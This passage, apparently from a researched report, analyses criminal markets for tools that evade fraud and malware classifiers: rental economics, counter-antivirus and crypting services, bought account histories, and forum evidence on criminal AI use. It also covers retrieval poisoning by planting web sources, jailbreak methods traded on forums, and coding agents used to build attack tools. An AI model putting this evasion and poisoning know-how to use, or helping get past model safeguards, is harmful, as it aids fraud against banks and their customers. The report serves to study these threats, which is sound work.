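If nobody rents the tool out, it is worth building only for a thief with more than 6,250 stolen cards, which would cost €125,000 to buy. Once a specialist rents it out, a thief needs only 63 cards for the rental to be worthwhile. The specialist recovers the €50,000 spent on building the tool after 100 rentals, without ever having to use a stolen card.

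Some sellers take a share of the proceeds instead of a fee. At 20%, the thief in the example would make €2.40 per card, so even someone with 50 cards would make €120. KillSec, a ransomware group whose suspected ringleader is 16, took 20% of each ransom from its affiliates until police dismantled it in autumn 2026, according to TechRadar's *Police take down dangerous KillSec ransomware gang*. But it still recruited skilled penetration testers and asked them for either a forum reputation or a $1,000 deposit.

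A rental market could also spread the attempts needed for learning across customers. A seller could pool early customers' results, as the gang in the earlier example did, and later customers could start with a trained policy.

However, a popular tool also produces many similar frauds, and the bank can train its next detector on those that customers report. In the example, the thief with 500 cards makes no money once the success rate falls to 21%. A seller may therefore do better with a few large customers than with a thousand small ones.

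### Private tests for malware writers

Malware writers, unlike card thieves, can pay for private feedback from the products they want to evade. A counter-antivirus service tests files against many antivirus engines without passing samples to the engines' makers. The public scanning service VirusTotal, by contrast, keeps every uploaded file, according to heise's *Operation Endgame*, so a malware writer who tests a program there may expose it, and every rejected version could become a training example for the next detector.

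An attack that learns by trial and error needs many verdicts on whether files are detected, and a counter-antivirus service supplies them without showing the queries to antivirus makers. With such a service, even a tool that succeeds 8% of the time, like Outflank's, is good enough, because an attacker can privately test its outputs until one evades detection.

The answers are incomplete, though. The service presumably has to stop each product from contacting its maker, since the contact could reveal the file. If so, it cannot test the cloud checks described earlier.

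Payment fraud has no obvious equivalent, because a bank's detector runs on the bank's computers and uses records that only the bank holds. A seller could offer a surrogate model, but not the detector itself.

### AVCheck and the effect of takedowns

On May 27, 2025, American authorities, working with Dutch and Finnish police, seized four domains and the server behind them. One domain belonged to AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes as one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world. The operation also shut down related services that offered crypting, the use of software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. With both kinds of service, a criminal could follow the same loop as the reinforcement learning experiments, manually or automatically, by disguising a file, testing it, and repeating until nothing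 flagged it.

Investigators made undercover purchases and confirmed that the services were designed for crime, according to *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas. Court documents also allege links to known ransomware groups. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, citing the filings, reports that the FBI said the people behind the Ryuk ransomware had used one of the crypting sites. The FBI connected the same site with at least 37 other investigations across 29 of its field offices. Crypting services cost from $15 to $1,000, depending on how often the customer wanted to test.

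The Dutch police also set up a fake login page to warn AVCheck's users, and said the investigation had produced key evidence about its users and administrators. In January 2026, Dutch military police arrested a 33-year-old man at Schiphol Airport whom investigators suspect of running the service. Hackread's *Dutch Police Arrest 33-Year-Old Suspect Linked to AVCheck Malware Network* reports that data from AVCheck's servers led investigators to the man and to two companies in Amsterdam. Red Hot Cyber reports that the suspect had moved to the United Arab Emirates shortly after AVCheck closed.

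Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the counter-antivirus market since the seizure, so it isn't clear whether malware writers now test less, pay more or simply use another service. Other criminal services have recovered to varying degrees:

- In June 2026, police and Microsoft acted against StealC, a program that steals passwords, and two other malware operations. ITPro's *‘This operation marked a shift in strategy’* puts the total at 326 servers. In November, police took down another 102 StealC servers, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). The operators may have rebuilt, or the first action may have missed some servers.
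- After an operation in July 2025, a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic became less active but soon recovered, according to Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026).
- The ransomware group LockBit, which police disrupted in 2024, had only limited success when it tried to return in 2025.

Europol also reports that after police closed a large drug market in June 2025 and two other big markets shut down, a new one opened in July with about 42,000 listings and had about 64,000 by the end of November. But criminal markets now last for less time on average, and their users trust them less. Takedowns therefore seem to raise the cost of trading without stopping it, and that added cost can matter a good deal to a buyer whose profit is €8 per card.

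### Buying an account with a past

In the payment experiments, aggregated features protected the bank because the thief couldn't set them. A thief can get around some of this protection by buying an account that already has a history. *‘Dark web a de-facto fraud superstore’* (Tredger, 2026) summarises a LexisNexis Risk Solutions study of what fraudsters can buy, including beginners' tutorials and ready-made fraud kits. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports on a similar study by the security firm Halcyon. The table matches some of these products with the checks they are meant to defeat.

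| For sale | What the buyer gets past a check | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts that have already passed identity checks | A verified owner, and sometimes an ordinary account history | Tredger |
| Established email accounts | An address that isn't new | Tredger |
| Devices set up to pass basic fraud checks | A device that seems normal | Tredger |
| Connections through other people's homes | A plausible location | Europol |
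| Phone numbers in bulk | Many accounts that seem to belong to different people | Europol |
| Voice and video deepfakes | A face or voice for an identity check | Muncaster |

The connections are a particular problem for the Milan group's countermeasure, which trains the detector partly on frauds from unfamiliar networks. But a bought history is much less useful to a thief than control over the features. The thief can't choose what the previous owner did, and the history makes a sudden change in the account's behavior easier to notice.

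These products also raise the cost of each attempt. If they added €10 per card in the earlier example, a thief would need a success rate above 30% to make a profit, even if the tool were free.

Illicit markets also sell synthetic identities, which combine real and invented details into a person who doesn't exist. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that complete ones sell for as little as $200. The low price isn't evidence that lenders will accept these identities, and it may even mean that many of them don't work.

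Several of the most striking 2026 figures come from companies that sell protection against the same crimes. Halcyon counted 38 posts that mentioned AI-powered crime tools in December and 1,486 in February. The company also found that sellers use bots to advertise and take orders, so a rise in posts needn't mean a similar rise in sellers or buyers. One seller in Halcyon's study claims that its product gets past identity checks 92% of the time.

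In October 2025, police arrested seven Latvians who ran a SIM farm, a bank of devices that operate large numbers of phone cards. They seized the equipment, which included at least 1,200 devices and 40,000 cards. Europol reports that customers used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. Bulk accounts are useful for poisoning as well as fraud, because a spammer needs many of them to outvote a webmail provider's real users on which messages are spam.

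### Sellers who cheat and tools that fail

Criminals who buy tools have no consumer protection. Europol describes as endemic the exit scams in which a market's administrators disappear with their customers' money. If half of all sellers took the €500 fee and delivered nothing, a thief would pay an average of €1,000 for each working tool and need 125 cards to break even instead of 63. A tool that doesn't work is worse than one that never arrives, because the buyer also loses cards testing it.

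Fraudsters also complain about the defences. LexisNexis found forum posts about identity checks that look for blood flow and tiny muscle movements in the face. One user wrote, "There is no bypass." Others discussed latex masks. LexisNexis sells identity checks, so it has a reason to publicise these complaints, and one user's complaint doesn't prove that a check is unbeatable.

Hughes and colleagues have the best independent evidence on whether criminal AI tools work. They collected 97,895 forum threads that mentioned AI between November 2022 and December 2025, read a sample of about 3,200, and later extended the collection to July 2026. Until late 2024, sellers regularly advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime. Buyers mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future or reported that the code didn't work. One product's apparent developers eventually admitted it was just an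 unrestricted ChatGPT.

Novices gained little from AI, partly because they couldn't recognise or correct its mistakes and partly because ready-made scripts were easier to use. People who could already program saved time. The clearest uses were in spam, fake accounts and romance scams. Fraudsters in these areas already relied on automation and used AI to make it less repetitive, which matters because repetition is one of the things classifiers detect.

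Sandle's *AI-as-a-service* (2026) likewise describes a criminal economy based more on sharing prompts, tools and access than on developing AI. This trade is unreliable. Hughes and colleagues saw a marked increase in fake offers of access to commercial models in 2026, and from late 2024 users complained that methods for getting around a model's safeguards usually stopped working within days.

These findings don't rule out Halcyon's, because one study mostly counts what sellers advertise and the other mostly examines what buyers manage to do with it. The forums in the Cambridge-led study are also open to anyone, and a gang with a profitable method has good reason not to share it there.

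### Has anyone found a learned attack for sale?

No public account seems to document criminal markets selling reinforcement-learning tools for evading classifiers, or tools for poisoning their training data. This is only weak evidence that no such tools are sold, because Hughes and colleagues searched for general terms such as "machine learning", not for either kind of attack by name.

A buyer might not know how a tool works. A crypting service could use a bandit algorithm like MAB-Malware's to choose its changes, or employ somebody to make them by hand, and its customers would see only that their files passed.

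Still, a thriving criminal trade in trained policies would be a little surprising. Hughes and colleagues argue that the criminal underground has no research funding, little capital and poor ways of spreading technical knowledge. Its members are good at adapting mature technology and building a business around it, but they rarely invent new technical methods, and laboratory demonstrations are a poor guide to what they will adopt.

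The closest thing to poisoning that these markets sell is its ingredients, such as bulk accounts that can cast false votes. Hughes and colleagues also found forum users trying to influence chatbots by planting material on websites the chatbots use as sources. One user claimed to own more than 30% of the sources a chatbot used on one subject, though this hadn't brought in any visitors. Planting material this way changes what a model retrieves when it answers, but doesn't necessarily affect its training.

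### What attackers have actually done

The known incidents mostly involve simple methods. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't identify any real attacker who had computed gradients to evade a classifier. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for systems that detect network intrusions, but it relies on the same research, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding. It argues that outsiders can't see such a system's gradients or easily query it, and that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

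Nor does an absence of gradient attacks settle the question for reinforcement learning. FRAUD-RLA and REPLICANT don't need the target's gradients, only its decisions.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems describes a tax fraud in China in which two people bought high-resolution photographs of faces and personal details on a black market, then used software to turn the photographs into moving videos. They used modified phones to feed the videos to a government face-recognition system in place of the live camera picture. Starting in 2018, they used this access to issue false invoices worth roughly $77 million. This was an evasion attack in the sense that a classifier accepted a false input, but the pair didn't have to search for the classifier's decision boundary. They needed a convincing input and a way to bypass the camera, and they could buy most of what that took.

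The real cases described earlier, such as the spammers' false votes and the phishers' blurred images, were similarly simple.

All these records contain only what somebody noticed. Even if investigators found a fraud planned by a trained policy, they would see the payments but not the software that chose them. Simple methods are almost certainly much more common than learned ones, but the evidence can't put a useful upper limit on how common learned ones are.

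### Coding agents and public code

Attackers may soon need sellers less. If an AI coding agent cut the cost of building the tool in the first example from €50,000 to €2,000, a thief with 250 cards could build it and break even. A renter needs only 63 cards, but a thief who built the tool wouldn't risk being cheated by a seller, and the police would have no shared service to seize.

The Outflank demonstration suggests that a coding agent would save money mainly by replacing specialist labour, since training the model cost little compared with about three months of specialist work. Hughes and colleagues found that criminals began to adopt Claude widely for coding in early 2026, much as legitimate programmers did. The criminals used it overwhelmingly for ordinary software, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. The data end in July 2026, so they don't cover models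 released since.

General AI products have already replaced some criminal ones. When forum users asked for bots that could browse websites more like humans, others generally told them to use mainstream companies' agents. Those companies' safeguards therefore have some effect on this market. Hughes and colleagues found that the safeguards added enough cost and trouble to hinder novices and large-scale use, but not a determined attacker.

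Leaked and published code makes attacks easier still. Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and partly attributes the ease of starting new ones to leaked code and AI tools that assemble it. Researchers have published much of the code for evasion attacks, including programs that Košťál and Jureček reused. Most commercial products resisted those programs, so downloading one doesn't give a novice a working attack. A capable agent might be able to adapt one of these programs to a newer target, especially with private access to the product.

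Payment fraud would change less, because writing the code was never the only obstacle. An agent can write a version of FRAUD-RLA, but the thief still has to steal 4,000 cards and a bank's past transactions, or buy them.
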